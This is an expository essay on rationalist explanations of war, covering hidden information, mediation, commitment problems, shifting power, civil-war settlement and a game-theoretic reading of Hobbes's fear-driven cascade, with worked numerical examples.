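The proof uses a result called the revelation principle to cover every procedure the sides could follow, including a year of letters or a conference with forty rounds of voting. Suppose we know how each kind of B would behave in a given procedure. We can then replace that procedure with a neutral official who asks B which kind it is and carries out the result that kind's behaviour would have produced. B has no reason to lie to the official, since lying would have the same effect as acting like the other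 kind of B in the original procedure, which B had already decided against. Every procedure therefore has the same results as some procedure in which the sides report honestly, so it is enough to check those.

The 11 percent depends on the cost of war being low compared with the uncertainty. In general, some risk of war is unavoidable when the total cost is less than the gap between B's two chances of winning, multiplied by the probability that B is weak. Here that product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total cost is 0.2. If the total cost were 0.4 or more, A would rather give every B what a strong B demands than fight. Fey and Ramsay point out that an outsider can also remove the risk with a subsidy. In this example, a superpower that added 0.2 to the prize could give B its 0.7 and A its 0.5. When the cost of war is very low, though, the subsidy may have to be nearly as large as the prize.

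The risk can be greater when both sides have secrets. Baliga and Sjöström consider two countries that each know only their own strength, which could lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 50 percent if the two are equally strong and can range from 10 to 90 percent if they are not. With total costs of 0.2 again, their formula gives a chance of war of at least 25 percent. If A's chance could only vary between 30 and 70 percent, the sides could avoid war altogether. The result depends on how wide this range is, not on whether the two sides are about equally strong, so the model does not support Blainey's view that an even balance is the most dangerous. Two countries that know they are evenly matched can split the prize about evenly, while two that agree on which is stronger may still have to fight if they don't agree on by how much.

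### What mediators and inspectors can do

In the example with one hidden strength, a mediator can't bring the risk of war below 11 percent, but the sides may need one to get it that low, because A can exploit B's admission that it is weak. In the scheme above, an honest weak B gets about 0.42, which leaves A with 0.58. But once A knows that B is weak, it expects to win 70 percent of the time, so war is worth 0.6 to it, and it would reject the deal and attack. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to be honest.

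Fey and Ramsay drew attention to this problem. Baliga and Sjöström report that Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) showed how a mediator can solve it. Each side talks to the mediator in private, and the mediator's proposals do not reveal everything the sides have said. The following scheme applies this method to the example. Imagine 135 disputes, with B strong in 27 of them.

| What happens | Strong B | Weak B |
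|---|---|---|
| Mediator proposes 0.7 for B | 12 | 8 |
| Mediator proposes 0.4 for B | 0 | 100 |
| Talks fail and the sides fight | 15 | 0 |

When A hears a proposal of 0.4, it knows that B is weak, but the proposal gives A 0.6, the same as war would. When A hears a proposal of 0.7, there is a 60 percent chance that B is strong, so war is worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3 to A. The proposal also leaves A 0.3, so A has no reason to attack. A weak B gets about 0.42 on average, the same as it would expect from bluffing. The sides fight in 15 of the 135 disputes, or 11 percent.

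To keep the number of wars as low as possible, the mediator has to let some of them happen. When the talks fail, A can work out that B is strong, and both sides would then prefer a settlement. But if the mediator stepped in again to arrange one, claiming to be strong would no longer be risky, and every weak B would do it.

The calculations so far assume that B cannot prove anything about itself. If inspectors could show A whether B was strong, both sides would know the odds and could divide the prize accordingly. Inspectors can easily check some facts, such as whether a country has nuclear weapons, but morale and the quality of a plan are harder to check.

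A firm can open its books to a union, as Chun and colleagues pointed out, but governments are more reluctant to invite inspectors because evidence about an army can help the enemy. Baliga and Sjöström mention a rebel group that could prove its strength by naming its financial backers, after which the government could cut them off. They also explain how a country that refuses inspection may be able to deter its enemies without provoking other neighbours. A country known to be unarmed invites attack, while one known to be well armed may frighten neighbours that would otherwise have left it alone. Proving their strength is often risky for governments, though machines that can show a rival their own workings might face fewer of these obstacles.

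### Can both sides be optimistic?

Many historians and political scientists say that wars start because both sides expect to do well. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational sides cannot go to war for this reason if both must consent to it.

They illustrate the argument with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower number loses 1, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody pays. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, because it beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob would reason the same way, so he will not play with a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, which makes a 5 unprofitable, and then each will play only with a 6.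 Two sixes tie and both players lose the fee, so they never play.

In Fey and Ramsay's argument, each country has private information about its own army. An opponent's willingness to fight suggests that it has seen something encouraging. If both countries want to fight, each should therefore infer that it has overrated itself or underrated the other, and they should settle. The conclusion holds even for some leaders who are not fully rational, such as those who take reports at face value or ignore some of what they learn.

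In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object that the argument lets each side impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. Unlike Alice, who can stop the game by declining, a country usually cannot stop an invasion by declining to take part. They say that in the ordinary model, where one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic. The side making the offer is confident enough of its opponent's weakness to offer little, and the opponent is in fact strong and refuses. They also regard this as a joint decision, since the first side could have secured peace with a more generous offer.

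Slantchev and Tarar are right about consent, at least for most wars of conquest. But Fey and Ramsay assume that war requires two willing sides only to isolate optimism from other causes, and their impossibility result about hidden strength assumes instead that either side can reject a settlement and fight. Slantchev and Tarar also use the word "optimistic" very broadly. With the numbers used above for hidden strength, A counts as optimistic in their model whenever it puts the chance that B is strong below about 71 percent. At 70 percent, A would expect to lose the war nearly two times in three, and it would still make the low offer. War happens in their model because A is willing to gamble that B will accept a low offer, even when A expects to lose if they fight.

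So a rational government should treat its rival's confidence as evidence, and a more intelligent government will presumably do this better. That would be enough to prevent war if both sides had to agree to fight, but governments are still tempted to bluff when either side can start a war alone.

### Wars that go on too long

A direct test of these theories would have to compare what each government knew before a dispute with how the dispute ended, but secrets are hard to measure. Fey and Ramsay derive one prediction that holds for every procedure when costs are hidden and the odds are known: a government with a higher cost of war never faces a greater risk of war. But to check this, a researcher has to estimate a cost that the government's rivals could not observe.

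The length of wars gives some indirect evidence. If the sides fight because they disagree about their strength or determination, fighting should settle the disagreement, and they should make peace once their estimates converge. Powell cites figures for 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. Only 13 lasted three years or more. Civil wars tend to last longer. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon, who collected the figures on civil wars, thinks that both sides usually understand each other's abilities, tactics and determination after a few years. If so, private information may explain how such a war starts but not why it continues a decade later.

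The figures show how long the wars lasted, not what anybody knew, so the objection depends on Fearon's judgement about what fighters learn. That judgement seems reasonable for a war in its tenth year but less obviously so for one in its second, and many wars between states ended before then.

Powell's other objection comes from the years before the Second World War. In the standard models, a fully informed government always prefers making a concession to fighting, so war should become less likely as the sides learn more about each other. For most of the 1930s, Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made larger and larger concessions, hoping that one would satisfy him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more certain of his aims and less willing to give way. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote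 to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

One could reply that Germany was the side with too little information. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had some reason to think it would back down over Poland. Powell accepts that this could explain the events of 1939 and the quiet months that followed, but he finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 this way, since by then Germany could hardly have doubted that Britain would fight.

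## Can rational sides fight because promises cannot be enforced?

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fight if their odds of victory are about to change. The side that becomes stronger may no longer want a deal that once suited both, and no court will make it keep its word.

A preventive war is one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call the situation that leads to it the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

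### A rival that is about to become stronger

In their model, A and B contest a territory that yields 1 in every period, forever. A payoff one period away counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is less than 1. If δ is 0.95, the territory is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. In each period, the sides either agree on how to share that period's yield or fight a war that gives the winner the territory for good. They cannot make binding agreements about later periods.

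Suppose B would win a war fought now with probability 0.3 and a war fought in any later period with probability 0.6. War would reduce each side's payoff by 2.

| | Value of fighting now | Value of fighting next period |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 | 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6 |
| B | 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4 | 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10 |

A and B could avoid war with a binding treaty. A permanent 70–30 division is worth 14 to A and 6 to B, which is 2 more for each than fighting now. But next period B could get 10 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 6.

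B could compensate A in advance, but the most it can offer is the whole territory for the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, B must get at least 10, which is worth 9.5 today. Peace therefore gives A at most 20 − 9.5 = 10.5. A expects 12 from war, so it attacks.

Neither government has misjudged anything. In this case, A's better foresight causes the war. If A had failed to notice that B was growing stronger, it might have accepted the 70–30 division and had at least one period of peace.

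### The general condition

Let B's chance of winning rise from p in this period to p′ in the next, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to A and B.

1. Next period, B can get p′/(1 − δ) − cB by fighting, so any peaceful arrangement must give it at least that much from then on.
2. B cannot get less than nothing this period. Counted from today, its total is therefore at least δ[p′/(1 − δ) − cB].
3. The whole territory is worth 1/(1 − δ), so peace leaves A with at most 1/(1 − δ) − δ[p′/(1 − δ) − cB].
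4. If A fights now, it gets (1 − p)/(1 − δ) − cA.

A prefers war when the amount in step 4 is larger than the amount in step 3, which simplifies to

(δp′ − p)/(1 − δ) > cA + δcB.

When this holds, no series of short-term deals can keep the peace, whoever makes the offers and however the sides negotiate.

With the numbers above, the left side is (0.95 × 0.6 − 0.3)/0.05 = 5.4. War is unavoidable unless A's cost plus 0.95 times B's cost is at least 5.4, or 27 percent of the territory's value. In the example, this sum is only 2 + 1.9 = 3.9. B's cost counts for slightly less because B would bear it a period later.

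### Why patience makes things worse

Patience helps players cooperate in ordinary repeated games. Two players who expect to keep playing the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if each threatens to stop as soon as the other cheats, and the threat works better the more they care about the future. Patience has the opposite effect here, as the same rise from 0.3 to 0.6 shows.

| Discount factor | Value of the territory | Costs needed to make peace possible | Costs as a share of the territory's value |
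|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.4 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.4 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 29.4 | 29% |

Baliga and Sjöström give two reasons why a patient side, A, may be more willing to attack its rival, B. First, war eliminates the loser, so B could not punish A later, and a patient A cares more about being permanently rid of B than about the one-time losses from fighting. Second, B can pay A only with one period's yield, which is worth less to a patient A because it is small compared with everything that follows.

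In the table, war looks less damaging to patient sides partly because its losses are a fixed amount, which shrinks relative to a prize that grows with patience. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction of the territory's value, which weakens the effect of patience but does not eliminate it. For the same rise in power, war must destroy at least 21 percent of the value to make peace possible when δ is 0.95, and at least 23 percent when the sides are almost perfectly patient.

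Tingley (2011) tested this prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future*. Participants in a laboratory game divided resources for real money while their bargaining strength changed, and he varied the chance that the game would continue. A higher chance led to more wasteful outcomes, as the model predicts. So the familiar advice to give rivals a longer shared future can make outcomes worse when one of them is about to become stronger.

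### Concessions that make the other side stronger

The deal itself can also shift power. Land provides taxes, soldiers and defensible positions, so a country that gives up land to satisfy a rival may soon find that rival stronger and demanding more. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders.

In their example, the whole prize is worth 1, and fighting a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If B holds a share x, it wins a war with probability 0.5 + 0.4x. If B starts with 0.1 of the prize, it has a 54 percent chance of winning. After subtracting the loss from fighting, war is worth 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44 to B. That is much more than the 0.1 it holds, so A will have to give something up to avoid a war.

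If B's strength did not depend on its share, any division that gave B between 0.44 and 0.64 would be better for both sides than war. But a larger share makes B stronger, and B can still fight after taking it. With a share x, war is worth 0.5 + 0.4x − 0.1 to B, so B will stay peaceful only if x is at least 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667. A has a 46 percent chance of winning if it fights at once, so war is worth 0.36 to A and it will give up at most 0.64. That is less than B needs to stay peaceful, so no concession can prevent war.

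In this example, A cannot appease B because B is poor. If B already held 0.2, it would have a 58 percent chance of winning, and A would be willing to concede up to 0.68, enough to satisfy B. With only 0.1, B is weak enough that A prefers to fight it before it grows.

### Paying in slices

A country can sometimes avoid war by making concessions, even if they strengthen its rival. In Fearon's 1996 model, a country can hand over territory a little at a time, and the two sides never fight as long as a small transfer causes only a small change in their chances of winning.

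In each period, A offers just enough to make B indifferent between fighting at once and accepting this slice and expecting another. Suppose wealth and power are linked as in the last example, but the territory yields 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.95. The territory is then worth 20, so a cost of 2 for each side is still a tenth of the prize. B's share rises from 0.1 to about 0.14 in the first period, reaches 0.39 after ten periods and 0.53 after twenty, and approaches 0.667 in the long run.

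So A eventually gives up a share that it would have gone to war to avoid giving up all at once. It accepts this because it keeps most of the territory in the early periods, which count the most. Counted from the start, the gradual deal is worth 11.2 to A and fighting is worth 7.2. B gets 8.8 either way, so the whole gain from avoiding war goes to A. If B starts with more than 0.667, the roles reverse and A takes territory from B slice by slice.

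The solution works only if B does not attack right after receiving a slice of land, when it is stronger than it was during the negotiation. B must either be able to keep a promise for one period or need that long to turn the new land into military strength. Baliga and Sjöström treat either condition as sufficient. The second seems the safer assumption, since building an army takes time even if B does not intend to keep its promise.

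Gradual deals can fail if a piece of territory, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, abruptly changes the odds of winning a war, because one side cannot hand over half of the advantage it gives. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967 as places that were themselves sources of military power. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in the odds can lead to war if the sides are patient enough, which would make most borders dangerous. Powell objects that this happens only because the losses from war become negligible for very patient sides. If war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, B's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain, and few ridges or rivers are likely to change the odds that much.

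### One mechanism behind several causes of war

Powell argues that preventive wars and wars over self-defeating concessions have the same underlying cause. In his account, no deal can hold if the amount a side could secure by fighting grows, from this period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting now.

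In the example of the rising rival, fighting is worth 4 to B now, and the 10 it could get next period is worth 9.5 today. B's prospects therefore grow by 5.5, which is more than the surplus of 20 − 12 − 4 = 4, so the sides fight. A mountain pass can have the same effect by sharply improving B's prospects. Powell extends the argument to first-strike advantages, since a government that negotiates when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first.

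The same problem arises in domestic politics. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) identifies it in several theories that economists and political scientists had developed separately. In a model of coups by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the poor govern and the rich can seize power during an economic crisis. The poor can lower taxes to try to prevent a coup, but not below zero. A year without taxes may not be enough for the rich, who know that the poor will raise taxes again once the crisis has passed. So they may launch a coup while they can, even though it destroys part of the country's income.

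This unification matters because "commitment problem" could otherwise become a label for any war that nobody prevented. Powell also argues that grouping wars together would explain little if promises failed for a different reason in each. His condition is more demanding because it requires one side's prospects to grow by more than the two sides together would save through peace.

This explanation may be weak because it depends on power shifting far and fast. Powell notes that governments can respond to a rival's growth by spending more on their own armies, so it is unclear how often such shifts happen. He says it is an open question how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict.

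New weapons are one plausible source of sudden shifts in power. In a model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that Baliga and Sjöström describe, B can secretly invest in a military technology that will be ready one period later, and A sees only imperfect signs of the investment. Even patient governments may fail to reach an understanding in which A makes generous offers and B does not invest. A very patient B has the most to gain by cheating, because the cost of the programme is temporary and the gain in power is permanent. In a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, programmes progress through several stages, and A may wait a long time and attack once it believes the weapon is almost finished. These results depend on A being unable to match B's investment.

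### Why civil wars are hard to settle

After a war between states, both armies can go home and keep their weapons. Rebels who agree to rejoin a country usually have to disarm. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) identifies this as the main difference between the two kinds of negotiation. The settlement itself creates a large shift in power, because once the rebels have handed over their guns, they depend on the goodwill of the government they were fighting.

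Fearon's model of civil war shows how a promise of autonomy can fail even if the government wants to keep the peace. In the model, the government is usually strong, and the rebels then have to accept whatever it offers. Occasionally it is weak, perhaps after an economic or political shock, and the rebels can fight for independence. Each period of fighting ends in victory for one side or in a stalemate.

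Suppose the government is weak in one period out of twenty, and controlling the region is worth 1 per period, with a discount factor of 0.95. While they fight, each side gets only 0.2 per period. In each period of fighting, the rebels have a 10 percent chance of winning independence and a 10 percent chance of defeat, after which they must wait for the government to be weak again. With these numbers, fighting is worth about 11 to the rebels. They would accept permanent control of a little over half the region instead, and the government would also prefer that to war.

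But the government will almost certainly be strong again next period and will then have no reason to keep its word. It can credibly offer the rebels at most full control of the region for the current period. That control, together with the chance to fight during some later crisis, is worth only about 6.4 to them, so they go to war now.

Partition would let the rebels keep their weapons, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that each side would have to pay for its own army, and that the two populations may be too intermingled to divide. A democratic government can instead offer constitutional protection, such as a rule that only a large majority can change the minority's rights, enforced by independent courts. This helps only while the courts stay independent and the majority does not rewrite the constitution. Some long-ruling authoritarian leaders have managed without such rules by building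 a reputation for sharing the spoils of power with opposition groups.

### What the evidence shows

Nobody can directly observe what share of a territory a government would have accepted if it could have trusted its rival's promises. Experimenters can study this kind of choice more directly because they control the odds and can tell the players what those odds are. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2017) compared bargaining with and without a commitment problem, and with and without private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When a coming shift in power created that problem, adding private information made no significant difference.

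The experiment supports the emphasis Powell and others put on commitment problems, at least when power is shifting. It is also evidence against the worry that real people might not think far enough ahead to fear a future demand. It cannot show how often governments face large enough shifts in power for this problem to arise.

Evidence from real wars is less direct. Powell cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin, who picked 30 cases at random from the 139 civil wars that had begun since 1945 and examined each in detail. Wars were more likely to end after a change in foreign support for one of the sides. Most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war itself, which makes it more plausible that they helped to end it. They also illustrate how abruptly power can shift. But the study concerns how wars end, and it does not prove that fear of such shifts starts them.

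The strongest statistical support that Powell reports comes from American state politics. Rui de Figueiredo studied when legislatures give the governor a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a budget. A party that controls the legislature but expects to lose it can use the veto to protect its policies if it usually holds the governorship. The evidence fitted this prediction. In a related study with Richard Vanden Bergh, he found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they expected their control to be temporary.

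So politicians do accept waste to guard against losing power. But in a legislature, a few seats can suddenly turn a minority into a majority. Powell acknowledges that this limits how far the findings apply to war, where power rests on armies and money and sudden shifts in it are harder to explain.

### How do such wars end?

If the sides fight because they cannot trust each other's promises, it is hard to see why they ever stop. In the model of the rising rival, the war ends because one side is eliminated. But most wars between states end with a negotiated settlement that both sides survive. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) conclude in *The Armed Peace* that shifting power does not fully explain war unless the explanation also includes how fighting removes the problem.

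One model treats war as a series of battles between fully informed sides. Peace requires each side to believe that a surprise attack would lead to a long and destructive war. But both would want to settle soon after such an attack, so neither can credibly threaten a long war, and deterrence fails. Fighting gradually destroys what the sides could gain from more fighting, which eventually makes their threats credible and allows them to make peace. By then, both may be worse off than if they had conceded everything at the start.

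In Powell's later model of civil war, fighting continues while power is shifting rapidly towards the government and stops once the shift slows, because the government's promises then become believable. In Fearon's bleaker model, the rebels may refuse a ceasefire because the government could use it to recover, and the war continues until one side has won completely.

Ceasefires can cause the same difficulty in wars between states. Baliga and Sjöström recall that American troops halted their advance on Mexico City in 1847 to negotiate, and the Mexican army used the pause to regroup. The two sides could have agreed not to regroup during the talks, but they would first have had to negotiate that agreement and then enforce it.

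### Making promises hold

Preventing a preventive war requires making peace at least as good as war for the side that would attack. In the example of the rising rival, A expected 12 from war and at most 10.5 from peace, so a remedy has to close a gap of 1.5.

An outside power could pay A the missing 1.5. B could also borrow the money to pay A, but lenders would need reason to believe B will repay them once it is strong. If B cannot make a binding promise to A, it may not be able to make one to a bank either. Foreign aid avoids this problem because nobody has to repay it.

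Slowing the shift in power can also prevent war. If B's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in equal steps over five periods instead of one, B could let A have the whole territory for those five periods. Peace would then be worth about 12.3 to A, slightly more than war. With only four periods, it would be worth slightly less than war. This assumes that B keeps growing stronger while it holds no territory, as it might if its strength came from industry elsewhere.

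A third party can also threaten to punish B if B attacks later. In the example, raising B's future cost of war from 2 to about 3.6 would make peace possible, because B would then demand less when it is strong. If B believed the threat, the third party would never have to carry it out.

Walter's evidence suggests that guarantees matter a great deal. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Civil-war negotiations succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and they usually failed when none did. Part of this difference may arise because cautious governments prefer to guarantee a peace that already looks likely to hold. Even so, the pattern fits the theory well, because an outside army replaces the protection that rebels give up when they disarm.

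But a guarantee is also a promise, and the guarantor may prefer to break it when the time comes. Schelling observed that no government can work out in advance what it will do in every situation. Baliga and Sjöström add that this leaves loopholes for a country that wants to get out of its commitments. A guarantor with troops in place, or with its own reasons to fear the rising side, should be easier to believe than one that has only signed a treaty.

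Arms control addresses the shift by stopping B from acquiring the weapons that would make it stronger, but it too depends on what the sides can check. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori modeled governments that can arm in secret. If neither side expected war, neither would buy hidden weapons. But if both were unarmed, either might gain by secretly arming and attacking. In their model, peace therefore cannot be certain, even when the sides know everything else about each other. An inspector who can reliably find hidden weapons removes this temptation, because A can then respond before B is ready to use them.

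## Was Hobbes right that fear alone can cause war?

Governments that negotiate usually give up some chance to attack by surprise. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that would have preferred peace may start a preemptive war to forestall an attack it believes is imminent. A preventive war is a response to a slower danger, a rival's growing strength.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known account of how fear leads to fighting. It appears in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he describes life without a government.

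### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes starts by claiming that people are roughly equal. The weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. He thinks people are even more equal in intelligence, and his evidence is that nearly everyone is content with their share. Because nobody is clearly superior, everybody can hope to get what they want. So two people become enemies when they want something they cannot both have.

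Someone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to take it, and perhaps to take the owner's life or liberty too. The invaders face the same danger from the next group. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence", and thinks the most reasonable response is "anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until nobody is strong enough to be a threat. Some people also enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, so even those who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to expand, because they could not survive for long by defence alone.

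Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people fight for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. A quarrel over reputation can begin with a word or a smile. He uses "war" to mean any period in which people know that others are ready to fight, just as "bad weather" means more than a shower or two.

Hobbes reminds readers who doubt this picture that they lock their doors at night, and their chests even at home, although laws and police protect them. Kings, who have no ruler above them, face one another like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies. But he thinks this hostility causes less misery than a war between individuals, because kings protect their subjects' work.

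For Hobbes, competition first gives people something to fear, so he does not quite say that fear alone causes war. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, stresses that, for Hobbes, even modest people fight over goods they need to survive and cannot share, and the fear of such fights then makes it reasonable to attack first. The existence of people who love conquest is only an additional reason to attack.

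In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes recommends taking turns or drawing lots for goods that people cannot share, much as Fearon did three centuries later. He also anticipates the problem Powell sees with lotteries, because he holds that people cannot rely on such agreements until some power makes everyone keep them.

### Which game was Hobbes describing?

The philosophers John Rawls and David Gauthier read Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by attacking, whatever the others do. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) object in *Unravelling into war* that this reading leaves no role for fear. Someone who would attack even a peaceful neighbour does not need to wonder what the neighbour intends. The reading also leaves out the modest people, who prefer peace to conquest.

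Hobbes had discussed such people in an earlier book, *De Cive*, where he denies that his argument implies people are evil by nature. He writes that even if "the wicked were fewer than the righteous", nobody can tell them apart, so the most decent people have to suspect others and sometimes strike first.

Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton treated the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma that people play repeatedly, which gives them a reason to care about their reputations. Hampton attributed the violence to short-sighted people who do not realise they will meet again. Schaefer and Sohn reply that Hobbes does not blame fools for the war, since he thinks attacking first is reasonable.

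In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler (2009) proposes the stag hunt instead, which philosophers often call the assurance game. In this game, people want peace but aren't sure that others will keep it. This fits the modest people well but leaves out the conquerors. Peace is also an equilibrium of the game, so the model does not show that war has to happen.

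The most plausible reading combines the two games, with a few people who would attack a peaceful neighbour and many who would not. Schaefer and Sohn build such a model with a whole range of types, in which people care how much they have compared with others. Baliga and Sjöström's version is easier to work through with numbers and shows how a few aggressors can lead everyone else into war.

### How the trap closes

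Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, quote Schelling's story of a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each further suspicion gives both another reason to shoot first.

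In the model that Baliga and Sjöström call the Hobbesian trap, two sides, A and B, each hold half of a territory worth 1, so peace is worth 0.5 to each. Both decide at the same moment whether to attack, and war follows if either does. They are equally strong, but attacking alone raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, a first-strike advantage of 0.3. If both attack, each is equally likely to strike first. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.25.

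Attacking also brings harms such as foreign condemnation or trouble at home, which lower the attacker's payoff by c. Each side knows only its own c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.29. A's payoffs are as follows.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 |
| A attacks | 0.8 − 0.25 − c = 0.55 − c | 0.5 − 0.25 − c = 0.25 − c |

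If B holds back, A gains 0.05 − c by attacking, so A attacks only if its private cost c is below 0.05. Economists call sides with such low costs hawks, and they make up about 8 percent of the total. If B attacks, A gains 0.3 − c by attacking too, which is always positive because c is never above 0.29. The other 92 percent are therefore security-seekers, who prefer to stay peaceful if their rival does but will attack if they expect to be attacked.

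Suppose A thinks B will attack with probability q. A's gain from attacking is then 0.05(1 − q) + 0.3q − c, so A attacks if c is below 0.05 + 0.25q. If B faces the same choice, each side's fear of attack makes it more likely to attack, which in turn raises the other's fear.

1. Hawks attack whatever they expect, so q is at least 0.077.
2. It follows that every side with a private cost below 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.077 = 0.069 also attacks. That is 15 percent of sides.
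3. With q at least 0.15, the cut-off rises to 0.088, and 22 percent attack.

Each increase in the number of attackers frightens a slightly more reluctant group into joining them.

| Step | Attack if private cost is below | Share of sides that attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.069 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.088 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.139 | 42% |
| 11 | 0.212 | 70% |
| 16 | 0.272 | 93% |
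| 18 | 0.293 | 100% |

By the eighteenth step, everybody attacks, and this is the only equilibrium. Each side gets at most 0.22, less than half of what it would have got in peace. Even the hawks would have been better off in peace, because they wanted to attack a rival that was holding back, but their rival attacked too.

The trap also depends on how many steps ahead the two sides think. If both stopped at the fourth step, only 29 percent would attack, and about half of all encounters would end peacefully. So better reasoning about the other side's reasoning makes war more likely here, unless it also helps the two sides learn each other's intentions or commit to not attacking.

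### What the trap depends on

Fear makes war unavoidable in this model only if there are a few hawks, meaning sides with a private cost below 0.05. Without them, a side that expected peace would have no reason to attack, so peace would again be an equilibrium, though fear could still sustain a war, as in the stag hunt.

The trap also requires that no side be too reluctant to attack. Suppose the private costs ran up to 0.31 instead of 0.29. About 4 percent of sides would then hold back even if they were certain their rival would attack, and the cascade would stop with two thirds of sides attacking. If the costs ran up to 0.40, it would stop with one sixth attacking. A few committed pacifists can therefore protect many others from the trap, because they make everyone a little less afraid.

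There must also be no large gaps between the different degrees of reluctance. If 8 percent of sides had a private cost of 0.04 and all the others had a cost of 0.2, the hawks' presence would raise the cut-off only to 0.07, so the others could keep holding back. Baliga and Sjöström assume that private costs are spread out enough to rule out a second, more peaceful equilibrium of this kind.

The size of the first-strike advantage matters most. If it fell from 0.3 to 0.28 and nothing else changed, there would be no hawks, and the only equilibrium would be peace. The switch from certain war to certain peace is this abrupt because, with these numbers, each side reacts almost one for one to changes in the other's cut-off. Real disputes are unlikely to change so suddenly.

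Hobbes was right that fear can turn a small danger into a general war, even among people who mostly want peace. But there must be some danger to begin with, and fear makes war certain only if striking first brings a large advantage and almost nobody refuses to do it.

### Showing peaceful intentions

When a security-seeker prepares to defend itself, a nervous neighbour can mistake the preparations for the start of an attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis called the resulting escalation the spiral model, a version of the security dilemma. In the game of chicken, a show of strength can make an opponent back down, but in the spiral model it makes a frightened opponent more likely to attack. In a model by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, more weapons can also make an attack more likely if they encourage preemption more than they deter it.

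One way to break the spiral is not to mobilise. Baliga and Sjöström adapt a model by Andrew Kydd in which each side first decides whether to mobilise its army, and only a mobilised side can attack. A side that does not mobilise therefore proves that it will not attack. With the numbers used above, about 13 percent of sides mobilise in equilibrium, and the chance of war falls from 100 percent to about 15 percent.

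This solution does not prevent every war. A side that stays unmobilised and meets a hawk gets −0.05, which is worse than fighting on equal terms, so fewer sides will take that risk when hawks are more common. Two nervous security-seekers who both mobilise will also fight, because each takes the other's mobilisation as a sign of hostility.

Friendly words can help even though a hawk can use them too. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium with three kinds of behaviour:

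- The most reluctant security-seekers send a friendly message, and hold back if they receive one.
- Hawks also send a friendly message, but attack anyway.
- Security-seekers with middling private costs send a tough message, because it lets them predict what the other side will do and match it.

A reluctant side that receives a friendly message then knows that it faces either another reluctant side or one of the rare hawks, and it may be willing to take the chance. The message rules out the middling types, whose fear would have carried the cascade upwards. Talk does not help if hawks are common or if every security-seeker loses little by attacking.

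Baliga and Sjöström recall the Greek writer Xenophon's account of a meeting where a Greek commander tried to end the suspicion between his army and the Persians. The commander said he had known people who struck first out of fear and did terrible harm to others who meant them no harm. Xenophon writes that the Persians later invited the Greek generals to another meeting, then seized and executed them.

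### Making attack less profitable

Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country can then fortify its border without frightening its neighbour. The example above supports the first part of this argument, since a slightly smaller first-strike advantage was enough to bring peace.

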